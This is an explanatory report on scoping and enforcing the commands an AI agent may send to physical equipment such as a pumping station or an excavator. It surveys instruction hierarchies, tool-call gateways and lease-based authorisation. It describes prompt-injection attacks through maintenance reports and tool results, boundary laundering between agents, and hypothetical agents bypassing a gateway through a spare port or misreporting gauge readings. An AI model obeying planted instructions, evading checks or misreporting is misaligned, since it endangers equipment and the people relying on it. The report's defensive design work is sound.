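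Reserving a command for people also assumes they can still give it competently. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. If the agent handles every routine evening, Lee may use the controls mainly in emergencies. The owner can deal with this by having operators run some ordinary shifts without the agent.

### Commands reserved for machines

People are too slow to issue some commands, such as the constant corrections a controller makes to pump speed. If a main breaks, a valve may have to close within seconds, before anyone has read the alarm. According to Malik, failures in networks can spread within seconds, while people take minutes to hours to investigate and repair them.

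People have to supervise a command beforehand if it executes too fast for them to stop. Oktenli argues that a supervisor never really authorised an action that the machine finished before they could intervene. He rejects slowing machines to human speed, because an adversary would not do the same. The pumping station has no such adversary, so its owner can slow the agent down where that is safe, as the 10-minute wait between changes does. But a valve that must close in five seconds can't wait, so people have to decide in advance exactly when it should close.

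A PLC or an interlock is better suited to fast commands than an AI agent, because it can close a valve sooner and an engineer can test its logic exhaustively. CISA warns that AI systems may miss the strict timing requirements of industrial equipment. An agent is more useful where people are slow because they have a lot to read and compare. In the live runs by Joo and Kim, the dew point of the air took 15 to 21 minutes to reach its target band after the first accepted command, which leaves plenty of time for a language model to respond.

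For the invented station, a reasonable division might look like this:

| Command | Who may issue it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the pump speed every second | PLC | People and agents are too slow |
| Close a valve after a main breaks | Interlock | It must act in seconds and in the same way each time |
| Set 3.5 to 4.5 bar | Agent or operator | Mistakes are cheap and reversible |
| Set any other pressure from 2.0 to 6.0 bar | Operator | Mistakes cost more |
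| Restart the pumps after a trip | Operator at the station | Someone should look at the equipment first |
| Move the trip point | Engineer, with a second person's approval | It changes the protection itself |
| Change the agent's scope | Engineer, with a second person's approval | It changes every later decision about the agent |

Machine-only commands still need an exception for breakdowns, since CISA wants any process that uses AI to be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control. The owner can add this exception to the operator's scope as a condition that lets Lee set the pump speed directly only while the automatic controller is off.

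### The cost of a scope that is too narrow

It is easy to overlook the harm from a narrow scope, because a refused command leaves no burst main to investigate. The break-even calculation can give a rough idea of where a limit should be. If a correct command is worth £500 and an issuer is wrong with probability p, the owner should accept commands for which a mistake costs less than:

500 × (1 − p) / p

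For the agent that is wrong 1% of the time, the acceptable cost of a wrong command is £49,500. In the earlier examples, a wrong command cost £2,000 at 4.2 bar and £100,000 at 5.0 bar. If the cost rises in a straight line between them, it reaches £49,500 at about 4.6 bar, so the agent's 4.5 bar ceiling is slightly cautious. If the agent's error rate fell to 0.2%, the acceptable cost would rise to £249,500 and the ceiling should be above 5.0 bar. Few owners will know these costs precisely, but they could tell from rough figures whether a ceiling is far too low.

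In the air-handling trial, where the agents worked under narrow limits, the safety layer refused 25 of the 61 commands that reached it. In 15 of those cases, the agent had chosen a setpoint that was off limits for that run. Eleven of those 15 requests were for the chilled-water setpoint. The agents were following good advice from the plant's own documentation, which recommends adjusting that setpoint together with the one they were allowed to change.

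Nine more refusals came from the cumulative limit. In one task, Joo and Kim asked the agent to warm a test chamber by 0.6 °C, and counted anything from 0.3 to 0.9 °C as success. The permitted setpoint range allowed about 1 °C of warming, but the limit of 3 °C on total changes reduced this to about 0.5 °C. The agent could therefore succeed at the task but could not reach the full 0.6 °C. One run ended early because the agent kept requesting further changes after it had reached the limit.

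The researchers had told the agents the goal but not the limits. Stating the limits would have prevented some of those refusals without widening the scope, because an agent that knows it may change only one setpoint can plan within that limit. But an attacker who takes over the agent would learn the limits too, though they could discover most of them by trial and error.

Tighter rules can also reduce how much work an agent finishes. Muruaga tested session-wide restrictions on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks while attackers plant instructions in the material the agents read. The restrictions cut the success rate of data theft from 75–100%, depending on the type of task, to zero. They also lowered the agents' utility score by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. That loss is acceptable where a leak would be serious, but perhaps not for an agent that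 only drafts maintenance schedules.

A narrow scope may make the system less safe. Zhang and Zhang argue that a narrow, fixed grant will eventually either stop a useful agent from finishing its work or bring back constant requests for confirmation. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents, and they cite earlier research showing that people grant too many permissions when prompts overwhelm them. They found that commercial agents tended to either prompt users frequently or rely on automatic approval that users could barely see or control.

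At the pumping station, a ceiling that is too low may encourage operators to approve requests without reading them or to let the agent use their sessions. Either practice effectively raises the agent's ceiling to 6.0 bar. The gateway's log can help the owner notice this in time. If operators approve nearly every request just above 4.5 bar, and those commands turn out well, a ceiling of 4.6 or 4.7 bar would probably be safer than the official 4.5.

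## Where and when a command is checked

A well-drawn scope protects the pumps only if every command is checked against it. Suppose the station's gateway enforces the agent's 4.5 bar ceiling, but a technician has left a spare network port on the PLC connected to the office network. If the agent finds that port, it can send a 6.0 bar command directly to the PLC, bypassing the gateway.

Since the early 1970s, computer scientists have used the term "reference monitor" for a component that allows or refuses every request a program makes. Every request has to pass through it, the programs it controls must be unable to alter it, and it should be simple enough for people to verify. Saltzer and Schroeder call the first requirement complete mediation, and the spare port violates it. If the agent could edit the gateway's rule file, it could alter the monitor. If the gateway used a language model to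 judge each command, nobody could verify in advance how the model would judge all of them.

The owner can put a check inside the agent's model, in a gateway or at the controller. The location determines what information the check can use, and checks in some locations are much easier to bypass than in others.

### Ranking instructions inside the model

The earliest place to stop a bad command is in the model, before the agent sends anything. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues proposed training language models to rank instructions by their source. They compared existing models to an operating system that runs every instruction in kernel mode, with full access to the machine, even when a stranger wrote it. They ranked the system message from the model's provider first, then the user's message, then whatever the model's tools return. OpenAI later added a rank for application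 developers, between the system message and the user.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the ranking as a rule. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and Cᵢ the set that the instructions at rank i permit. Starting from the top rank:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that leaves at least one response; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

At the station, the developer's message might limit the pressure to between 3.5 and 4.5 bar. If Lee then asks for at least 4.2, the allowed range becomes 4.2 to 4.5. The model should ignore an instruction planted in a maintenance report to set 6.0, because that is outside the range. But under the rule as written, it would follow a planted instruction to set 4.5. A station needs a stricter rule, under which the model treats tool results as information and never as instructions.

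The original work trained GPT-3.5 on synthetic conflicts between three ranks, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which proposes a method for five. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI made the conflicts harder by using a second model to write, test and revise messages that try to make the model being trained break a higher-ranked instruction. A short Python program then marks the response. Some tasks count a refusal as a failure, so that the model doesn't learn simply to refuse.

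This training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of the ranking from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks as they went, its score rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so about one attack in eight still worked. The model also became slightly less useful in ordinary conversation, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

Other models vary widely in how reliably they follow the higher-ranked instruction. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), of the security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, five times each. The best configuration followed the higher-ranked instruction 97.8% of the time and the worst 32.9%. On average, models followed the system message over a conflicting user message 84.6% of the time, but followed the user over a conflicting tool result only 69.6% of the time. The tool figure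 matters more at the station, because a planted line arrives through a tool.

Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every planted instruction in these tests. The tests used fixed templates, though, and a real attacker can keep rewriting the instructions. A detailed warning in the system message raised average resistance from 63.4% to 76.2%, but its effect depended on the model. One configuration of Grok 4.20 went from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Qwen 3 235B stayed at about 5%.

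Three or four ranks may also be too few for a station with a chief engineer, Lee, a trainee, a second agent and contractors. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 853 tasks in which each instruction was labelled with a privilege number, with up to 12 levels. Leading models completed about 40% of the tasks. Changing only the format of the labels lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 by more than 8%.

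The 40% pass rate understates how often models followed individual winning instructions, because a model had to follow all of them to pass a task. The coding tasks had six winning instructions on average. If a model followed each one 86% of the time, independently of the others, it would follow all six in about 40% of tasks. A 14% failure rate per instruction is still too high for a station.

Some models don't follow the ranking. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) sorts eight models into those that favour the system message, those that favour the user and those unaffected by the source. In Llama-3.1-8B, which usually follows the user, the researchers could predict from the model's internal activity which instruction it would follow. By changing that activity, they raised obedience to the system message from 13.2% to 53.0%, though only in four conflicts over formatting and style.

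Newer models may do better, but a trained ranking cannot be a reference monitor, because the check runs in the same model that the attacker is trying to influence. The ranking is still worth having, partly because it can prevent some harms that no command check can catch. If the agent tells Lee that the pressure is 4.0 bar when the gauge reads 3.2, it has sent no command for a gateway to block. But McCauley and colleagues found that models resisted planted instructions to misreport a tool's results only 45.4% of the time.

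### Checking tool calls in a gateway

A gateway doesn't have to judge the agent's reasoning, only what the agent sends. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe software that checks each of an agent's tool calls, the structured messages that name a tool and give values for its settings. Malik and colleagues' permission layers do a similar job for cloud networks. If Lee has asked the agent to keep the pressure near 4.0 bar, the rules might look like this in simplified form:

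```
forbid set_pressure   when bar > 4.5
allow  set_pressure   when bar >= 3.8 and bar <= 4.2
allow  read_pressure
```

Progent applies the "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. It therefore blocks a call to open the drain valve, which no rule mentions. The check uses no language model, so the same call always gets the same result under the same rules. After a refusal, Progent sends the agent a reason so that it can try another way to finish the task. A gateway can also check facts outside the call, such as whether a person has just adjusted the same equipment.

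Writing rules by hand for every task would take too long, so Progent has a language model write them from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outside. The model may propose changes as the agent learns more, and here an attacker has an opening. Progent closes it by comparing the old and new rules with ordinary software. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a change from P to P′ takes effect automatically only when:

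A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The comparison uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver searches for a call that the new rules allow and the old ones refuse. If the agent may currently set 3.8–4.2 bar, narrowing the range to 3.9–4.1 bar needs no approval. Shifting it to 4.0–4.4 bar needs approval, even though the range is no wider, because the agent could not previously set 4.3 bar.

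On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. These tests used GPT-4o, now an old model, and every proposed expansion was approved automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so the reviewer had fairly little to read.

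Most of the failures on ASB involved attack tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools. The solver can prove that a change doesn't widen the rules, but not that the original rules were right. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within the task's permissions and attacks that affect only the agent's text. When Progent is installed as a proxy between the agent and its outside tools, it doesn't cover tools built into the agent, which offer a way around the check, as the spare network port does.

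Owners will find it hard to choose between such gateways on the published evidence. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) points out that Progent and its rivals lack a shared formal definition of security by which to compare them.

### Separating the plan from the data

Progent's rules would still let a planted line set any pressure from 3.8 to 4.2 bar. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, also checks where each value came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains CaMeL's design, which builds on Simon Willison's idea of dividing the work between two language models.

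The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program, the plan. The quarantined model reads outside material and extracts information from it, but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls. If Lee asks for the pressure recommended in tomorrow's maintenance report, the plan might be:

```python
report = read_report("maintenance", "tomorrow")
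target = ask_quarantined_model("Recommended pressure in bar?", report)
set_pressure(target)
```

The plan is complete before either model has read the report. A planted line about the drain valve can no longer cause it to open, because no step in the plan opens a valve, but the line could still lead the quarantined model to return 5.9 as the recommended pressure. The interpreter therefore labels every value with its sources and who may read it, and tracks which values depend on which. A policy then checks the labels before each tool call. The owner could, for example, require Lee's approval for any pressure that came from a contractor's report. This is a practical form of the provenance tracking that Rajani and colleagues proposed.

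The privileged model has to plan for situations it hasn't seen yet, which is harder for some tasks than others. Plans for AgentDojo average about 5 tool calls and 4 branches. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, plans average 41 calls and 40 branches. A pumping agent that worked through the operator's control screen would probably need plans of that size, which is another reason for the owner to give the agent a proper interface.

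CaMeL checks its policies only when the plan reaches a tool call. If the agent has already closed one valve when the interpreter refuses the next step, the station may be left half-adjusted. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, examines the whole plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan into a map of possible states and has a model checker, a program that explores such maps, look for a path that breaks a rule. A rule can then cover things that must happen later, such as lowering the pressure again after raising it:

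AG(raised ⇒ AF lowered)

AG means "at every point on every path" and AF means "eventually, on every path". If the checker finds a path on which the pressure stays high, it returns that path and the privileged model can repair the plan. The method may reject some safe plans, because it allows for loops that repeat any number of times. It also shows only that the plan includes the step, which a pump failure could still prevent.

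CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent instructs another. Suppose a planning agent summarises the maintenance report and sends the summary to the pumping agent as part of its instructions. The pumping agent's privileged model treats the message as a request from its user, which gives the planted line the authority of an instruction. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this boundary laundering in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* and show that it can happen even when every agent runs CaMeL. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into two parts. One part contains instructions, and the interpreter rejects it if any of its text depends on a tool's output. The other contains data that the receiving agent's privileged model never reads.

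Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a version of AgentDojo with several cooperating agents. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Nearly all the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, although they warn that stronger attacks might succeed against it.

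The tests also used no policies on values, so they show that the plan was protected but give little evidence of protection against a planted value such as 5.9 bar. Outside data can still determine which branch of a plan runs. If the plan is to close a valve when the report mentions a burst main, a false mention will close it.

However, running CaMeL in each agent lowered task completion on another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average. At a pumping station, the drop may be acceptable for tasks that ordinary automation or Lee can take over.

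### Limits and exclusive access at the controller

The controller is the last place where a command can be refused, and a limit there still works if the gateway's rules are wrong. A PLC that receives a setpoint of 5.0 bar from the agent can reject it or reduce it to 4.5 bar. Reducing it keeps the process running, but the agent and the log may record a setpoint that was never in force, so the PLC should report the value it used.

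Like the interlock, physical limits at the controller can't replace permissions. In *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*, Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues (2026) simulated a 30-tonne excavator that receives work orders through a language model. In 32 trials with an empty bucket, a gateway that checked only physical limits prevented every unsafe motion but let the machine reach an unauthorised destination 8 times. A gateway that checked only permissions stopped every unauthorised destination but allowed 16 breaches of physical limits. With both checks, the machine had neither problem and completed all 32 trials.

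Controller limits also require that only one component can send commands to the actuator. In the excavator study that component is the gateway, and direct writes to the actuators fail. At the station, the firewall in front of the PLC achieves this only if someone also closes the spare port. If the gateway crashes, operators need another way to command the pumps that an agent can't use, such as the key-operated switch on the control panel.

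### The gap between approval and execution

A correct decision can become outdated before the equipment acts on it. Suppose Lee approves 5.0 bar at 18:04, a repair crew starts work on the main at 18:05, and the agent sends the approved command at 18:06. Lee's approval is genuine, but Lee would not give it at 18:06. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that a system that stores the result of a permission check must update it when the permission changes.

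Heydari Shahna and colleagues designed their excavator gateway to address this gap. The operator first issues a contract listing where the machine may dump soil, which movements it may make and within what numerical limits. The operator also grants a permission that expires and can be withdrawn early. The language model proposes an action, with a destination and a speed, and trusted software calculates the exact motion of the machine's swing, boom, arm and bucket.

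Each field of the proposal carries a signed record of its source. The type of movement, the destination and the units must come from a trusted command. Sensor observations may fill in only the numbers that the contract allows. An instruction in a site document to dump somewhere else therefore cannot supply the destination, even if the language model treats it as valid. The same rule would suit the pumping station, where a gauge could supply a pressure reading but only Lee could name a valve.

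The gateway then handles the approved motion in three stages:

1. At approval, it checks the permission and the motion and issues a lease, a signed record that is valid for one use. The lease covers the action, the exact motion, the machine's position, the contract, the permission and an expiry time. It contains hashes of the longer items, so any change to them shows.
2. At dispatch, when the motion is about to start, the gateway checks that the lease is genuine, current and unused, and that it matches the motion and the contract now in force. It also checks the operator's permission again and compares the machine's position with the approved starting point. Withdrawals of permission have to wait while this happens, so none can slip in between the check and the start. The gateway then marks the lease as used and releases the motion.
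3. During the motion, a monitor checks every 10 milliseconds that the permission and contract are unchanged and that the machine is on its planned path. If not, it requests a stop, and the machine needs a new lease to continue.

The position check has to tolerate some movement, because a machine with a full bucket never stays perfectly still. The software calculates a tolerance for each motion from how close the motion comes to the machine's mechanical limits. The tolerances ranged from 0.096 to 0.115 radians, or roughly 6 degrees. In the loaded trials, the machine had drifted slightly by the time of each of the 52 delayed dispatches, so a gateway that required an exact match would have refused them all.

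The researchers tested 14 versions of the gateway on 552 attack cases and 120 benign ones. A dispatch counted as unauthorised if the gateway released a motion that the operator's current instructions did not permit.

| What the gateway checked | Unauthorised dispatches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 504 |
| Physical limits | 504 |
| Physical and mission limits | 240 |
| Everything at approval, but only the lease's authenticity, expiry and single use at dispatch | 120 |
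| Full method without signed sources | 48 |
| Full method without checks for withdrawn permission | 48 |
| Full method | 0 |

The full method also accepted all 120 benign cases. A variant that required an exact position match stopped every attack too, but rejected 24 benign cases where the tool had drifted by 4 millimetres.

The most useful comparison is between 120 and 0 cases. Both gateways ran full checks at approval, so the difference comes from what they rechecked at dispatch. In the 120 cases, the operator had withdrawn permission, someone had substituted a different contract or target, or the state had changed. Rechecking is fast, since the full gateway's calls took a median of half a millisecond per case.

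Zero out of 552 is weaker evidence about new attacks. The researchers wrote 23 families of attack and ran 24 versions of each, so the result mainly confirms that the gateway works as designed. They also ran automated attackers that saw each decision and the reason for it, then adjusted their requests. These attackers beat every version of the gateway except the full method and the exact-match variant. All 5,120 of their attempts against the full method failed.

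In a digging simulation, the operator closed the dump site half a second after approval and about half a second before dispatch. The gateway that ran full checks only at approval let the machine drop its whole load on the closed site. The full method rejected the outdated permission, so the machine kept the soil in the bucket and dumped it under a new approval once the site reopened.

### Stopping after permission is withdrawn

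If the operator closes the site when the bucket is already moving, it is too late for the gateway to refuse the command. Without supervision during the motion, the excavator continued and dropped up to a full load of soil, 1.23 cubic metres, on the closed site. With supervision, it dropped nothing there if the closure came before dumping began. If the closure came during dumping, at most 0.33 cubic metres fell on the site, including soil already in the air.

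A loaded boom in mid-swing has momentum, so ordering every joint to hold its current position can't stop it instantly. In the simulation, the boom swung past that position, and the controller pulled it back with the swing motor at its limit for up to 3.2 seconds.

The full method plans a short stopping motion instead. For each joint, the position at time τ after the stop begins is:

u(τ) = c₀ + c₁τ + c₂τ² + c₃τ³ + c₄τ⁴ + c₅τ⁵

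The six coefficients follow from six conditions. The curve must start at the joint's planned position, speed and acceleration, and end at a chosen position with zero speed and zero acceleration. The software tries durations from 0.5 to 8 seconds, in steps of 0.05, and takes the shortest that passes its physical checks. It also curls the bucket back if the bucket would otherwise end tipped too far to hold its load.

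| Response to closure | Most soil on the closed site | Time to settle during a swing | Swing back | Peak share of nominal torque limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 0.24 m³ | 6.3 s | 24.9° | 102% |
| Planned stop | 0.33 m³ | 2.1 s | 0.05° | 74% |

Freezing did spill less soil, which might matter most if people were standing under the bucket. During a swing, though, a 25-degree movement backwards could hit someone who had assumed the machine was stopping. The figures suggest that the best stop depends on what the machine is doing, but the researchers didn't test a gateway that switched between the two kinds of stop.

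All the physical results, including the behaviour of the soil, come from simulation. The simulation pauses the excavator while the software computes the stopping motion, and this computation took a median of 142 milliseconds. A real machine would keep moving and spilling soil during that time. Detection within 10 milliseconds is therefore only a small part of the likely delay, and a safety guarantee would need an upper limit on computation time as well as a median.

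The security results also assume that the operator, gateway, motion planner, sensors and clock are trustworthy, and that an attacker can't reach the actuators directly. If an intruder altered the position sensors, a command could pass every check and the gateway could still release the wrong motion.

When the agent's token expires or Lee revokes it, the pumping station's gateway will refuse new commands, but the PLC will keep the last setpoint it accepted, which might be 5.0 bar. Shutting the pumps off immediately could send a pressure surge through the main, much as freezing the excavator strains its swing motor. The owner's fallback for each command therefore also has to cover the end of a permission. For example, trusted software with a permission that doesn't depend on the agent's token might lower the pressure from 5.0 to 4.5 bar in steps over several minutes.

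## When an operator and an agent command the same equipment

Suppose Lee lowers the station's pressure setpoint from 4.2 to 4.0 bar because a resident has reported a leak. A few minutes later the agent, preparing for evening demand, sets it back to 4.2. Both commands are within their issuers' scopes, so the gateway accepts both, and the leak gets worse.

A scope is a standing permission that determines whether an issuer may ever give a command. The gateway must also check whether the issuer may give it now, while another issuer is working on the same equipment. If the owner has set no rule for this, the latest command takes effect, and Lee and the agent can repeatedly undo each other's work without either exceeding their permissions.

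### NASA's authorisation manager

Engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center faced this problem with a machine that turned wastewater into drinking water. Its control software managed more than 200 sensors and actuators and ran the machine unattended around the clock from January 2001 to April 2002, but people still had to step in for some jobs. *Augmenting Automated Control Software to Interact with Multiple Humans* (Martin, Schreckenghost and Bonasso, 2004) describes a system for keeping those people from interfering with each other or with the automation.

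They distinguish three kinds of action. In a manual action, a person works directly on the hardware, for example by turning a valve. In a mediated action, a person instructs the control software, which does the work. In an automated action, the software acts in normal operation without a request from anyone. Manual actions are the hardest to coordinate because most hand-operated parts have no sensors, so the software relies on the person to report that a step is finished.

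The machine had four subsystems: a biological processor, a reverse-osmosis unit that forced water through membranes, an evaporator for the leftover brine, and a final purification stage. Someone who wanted to work on one of them went through a central authorisation manager:

1. The person asks the manager for permission to do a particular job, such as clearing deposits from the reverse-osmosis membranes.
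2. A program linked to the control software works out which subsystems the job affects, and lists any valves or pumps that are in the wrong state for it.
3. The manager grants or refuses a temporary hold on those subsystems.
4. If the person goes ahead, the control software prepares the machine, for instance by shutting down the reverse-osmosis unit. It asks the person to do any steps it cannot do itself.
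5. The person does the job, then releases the hold.

Martin and colleagues call the hold an "authorization". Unlike a scope, it ends when the job does.

The manager follows a locking rule. Let Auth(a, x) mean that a holds component x, and Sub(x, y) that x is part of y. When someone requests x, the manager grants it only if all of these are true for every a and y:

- ¬Auth(a, x), so nobody holds x itself
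- Sub(x, y) ⇒ ¬Auth(a, y), so nobody holds anything that contains x
- Sub(y, x) ⇒ ¬Auth(a, y), so nobody holds any part of x

Suppose one crew member holds the reverse-osmosis unit while clearing its membranes, and a colleague asks for something else:

| Colleague's request | Does anyone hold it? | Does anyone hold a whole that contains it? | Does anyone hold a part of it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
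| Whole water system | No | No such whole | Yes, the reverse-osmosis unit | Refused |
| Biological processor | No | No | No parts in the model | Granted |
| Reverse-osmosis unit | Yes | No | No parts in the model | Refused |

Read literally, the formula would also stop the first crew member from extending their own hold to the whole system, because they already hold part of it. Under the paper's prose description, only other people's holds count, which seems more sensible.

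The rule is deliberately cautious. A job that affects one component locks its whole subsystem, and a job that affects several subsystems, or the flow between them, locks the entire machine. Replacing the reverse-osmosis membranes would lock the entire machine, because the neighbouring subsystems have to go into standby. The engineers did not yet have models detailed enough to show which jobs could safely overlap, and they reported no disadvantage from the rule for the few jobs they had considered.

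The manager coordinated people with each other better than it coordinated them with the automation. Explicit grants of permission to the control software were still only planned, so the software never held any. Instead, the software changed its behaviour to suit the person's task. For example, when someone cleaned the film of microbes out of the biological processor's tubes, the software suspended the automatic shutdowns triggered by unusual tube pressures. This kept the automation from interrupting the person, but a person could still unknowingly interrupt a critical automated operation.

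People could also bypass the manager. It did not check whether a user was qualified for a job, and anyone could walk up to the machine and switch off a pump. Martin and colleagues accepted this because the users were highly trained and the manager was meant for coordination, not access control. They also worried that a strict lockout could stop someone from taking urgent action on a life-support system. A pumping station can give its operators the same freedom, but it can't rely on an AI agent to wait its turn, because a prompt injection might make the agent ignore a hold. The gateway therefore has to enforce holds against the agent.

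### A check for recent human commands

The air-handling plant where Joo and Kim tested their agents uses a simpler method. Its safety layer checks every agent command and refuses any that arrives too soon after a person has sent the plant a command. The plant, at a Korean research institute, supplies very dry air to a test chamber, and several research groups use it daily. Operators can change its setpoints through the supervisory software or a web page.

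The agents succeeded in 12 of 14 live runs: all eight that adjusted the dew point and four of the six that adjusted the temperature. Both failed runs began on weekdays, when other people's experiments had left the chamber warmer than usual. In one, the agent sent no command for three hours, and the other ended after 41 minutes.

No person sent commands to the plant during any of the runs, so all 25 of the safety layer's refusals came from its other checks. The trial is good evidence that agents can work under such a layer, but it did not test how well the check for human commands resolves a conflict.

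Joo and Kim do not specify how long "recently" lasts, and the choice matters. If the pumping station set it to 30 minutes, the agent could not change Lee's 4.0 bar setting during that time, but afterwards it could go back to 4.2 bar even if the leak was still there. The check would also miss anything Lee did by hand, such as partly closing a valve, because no command would pass through the software.

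### Four rules for settling a conflict

The owner could settle the disagreement over the leak in several ways:

| Rule | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The human always wins | 4.0 bar | It doesn't settle a conflict between two people, and the person may be wrong or unable to act |
| The first holder wins | 4.2 bar, if the agent already holds the pressure for the evening | A routine job can block an urgent one |
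| The higher priority wins | 4.0 bar, if leaks rank above ordinary demand | Somebody has to rank the jobs, and an issuer may overstate its own |
| The safer command wins | 4.0 bar, if lower pressure is safer | The safer choice depends on the situation |

NASA's manager used the first-holder rule, which stops anyone from undoing a half-finished job. This is valuable when the job involves opening up a machine. However, the rule also lets a low-priority job block an emergency, and Martin and colleagues noted that even better models would not prevent this.

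Ranking jobs by priority deals with emergencies, but the gateway needs a reliable source for the ranking. If the agent could label its own requests "urgent", an attacker who hijacked it could do the same. The label should come from an operator, or from an alarm that the agent can't trigger.

Choosing the safer command works well if one direction is always safer, as when one issuer wants to shut a fuel valve and another wants to open it. An interlock applies this rule to a condition that engineers chose in advance. The rule doesn't work as well for water pressure, because lower pressure is safer for a leaking main but higher pressure is safer for a firefighter using a hose.

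For routine pressure changes, letting the operator override the agent seems the best default. Lee may know about a leak that doesn't appear in any data the agent can read, and can usually explain the decision to a colleague. The owner could keep the first-holder rule for conflicts between operators, and let the interlock override everyone. But "the human always wins" is an imprecise rule, as two aircraft systems show. Both are fixed programs, not AI agents, but they had to share control with people in much the same way.

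### MCAS and the pilots of the 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is part of the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX. When a pilot is flying manually with the flaps up and the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) gets too high, MCAS tilts the horizontal stabiliser (the small wing at the tail) to push the nose down. In the original design, a single faulty sensor could set it off.

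The pilots nominally had final control of the stabiliser. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, they could stop or reverse it at any time with switches on the control wheel. But if the angle of attack still appeared too high, MCAS would push the nose down again five seconds after they released the switches. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, traced this repetition to a design in which releasing the switches reset MCAS (FAA, 2020). Each new command moved the stabiliser by a further fixed amount, regardless of how far it had already moved. A full command moved it 2.5 degrees, which took about nine seconds at 0.27 degrees per second.

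On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. After the pilots retracted the flaps for the last time, the automation commanded the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each command, though only partly for the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed the following March after a similar sensor failure. The two accidents killed 346 people.

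A pair of cutout switches provided a more lasting override by disconnecting the stabiliser's motor. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew used them after several nose-down commands. The captain then reconnected the motor, the problem returned almost immediately, and he disconnected it again. The crew trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight, because the switches had also disconnected the pilots' own electric control of the stabiliser.

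The Ethiopian crew appear to have used the cutout switches too, but the stabiliser was still forcing the nose down when they did, so they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. The flight recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs from the pilots about half a minute before impact, which suggests that the motor was connected again. Another automatic nose-down command followed five seconds later. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* counts four MCAS activations on that flight and concludes that the crew eventually could not oppose them.

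A rule that gives the human's command priority therefore has to specify how long that priority lasts. The pilots could stop or reverse an MCAS command, but MCAS could issue another five seconds after they released the switches. The pumping station could have the same problem over a longer period if the agent set the pressure back to 4.2 bar every time the 30-minute window ran out.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS command and respond to it at once. When it tested this hazard in a simulator, it reproduced the movement of the stabiliser but not the other alarms that a faulty sensor would cause. On the three real flights, pilots also had a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude, and the NTSB found that none of the crews responded as Boeing had assumed. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by the committee's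 Democratic staff, also lists faulty assumptions about pilots among the causes, along with technical flaws and management failures. An owner who gives an agent wide permissions because "Lee can always overrule it" is making a similar assumption about Lee.

Boeing's redesign changed what the automation could do, as well as what pilots learned in training. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and won't use their readings if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can activate only once each time the angle gets too high. If a pilot uses the electric trim switches, MCAS pauses, and afterwards it can use only what remains of its original allowance. A separate limit stops it while the pilots can still control the aircraft's pitch with the column alone. The FAA also required that safe flight after a foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency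 procedure.

The shared allowance would suit the pumping station. If the agent may raise the pressure by 0.4 bar in an evening and has used 0.2 bar when Lee intervenes, it should have 0.2 bar left when it resumes. If each intervention reset the allowance, the agent could raise the pressure further every time Lee intervened.

### Taking control from a pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is the best argument against always giving the human's commands priority. When a fighter aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system pulls it up without waiting for the pilot. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying into terrain. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014.

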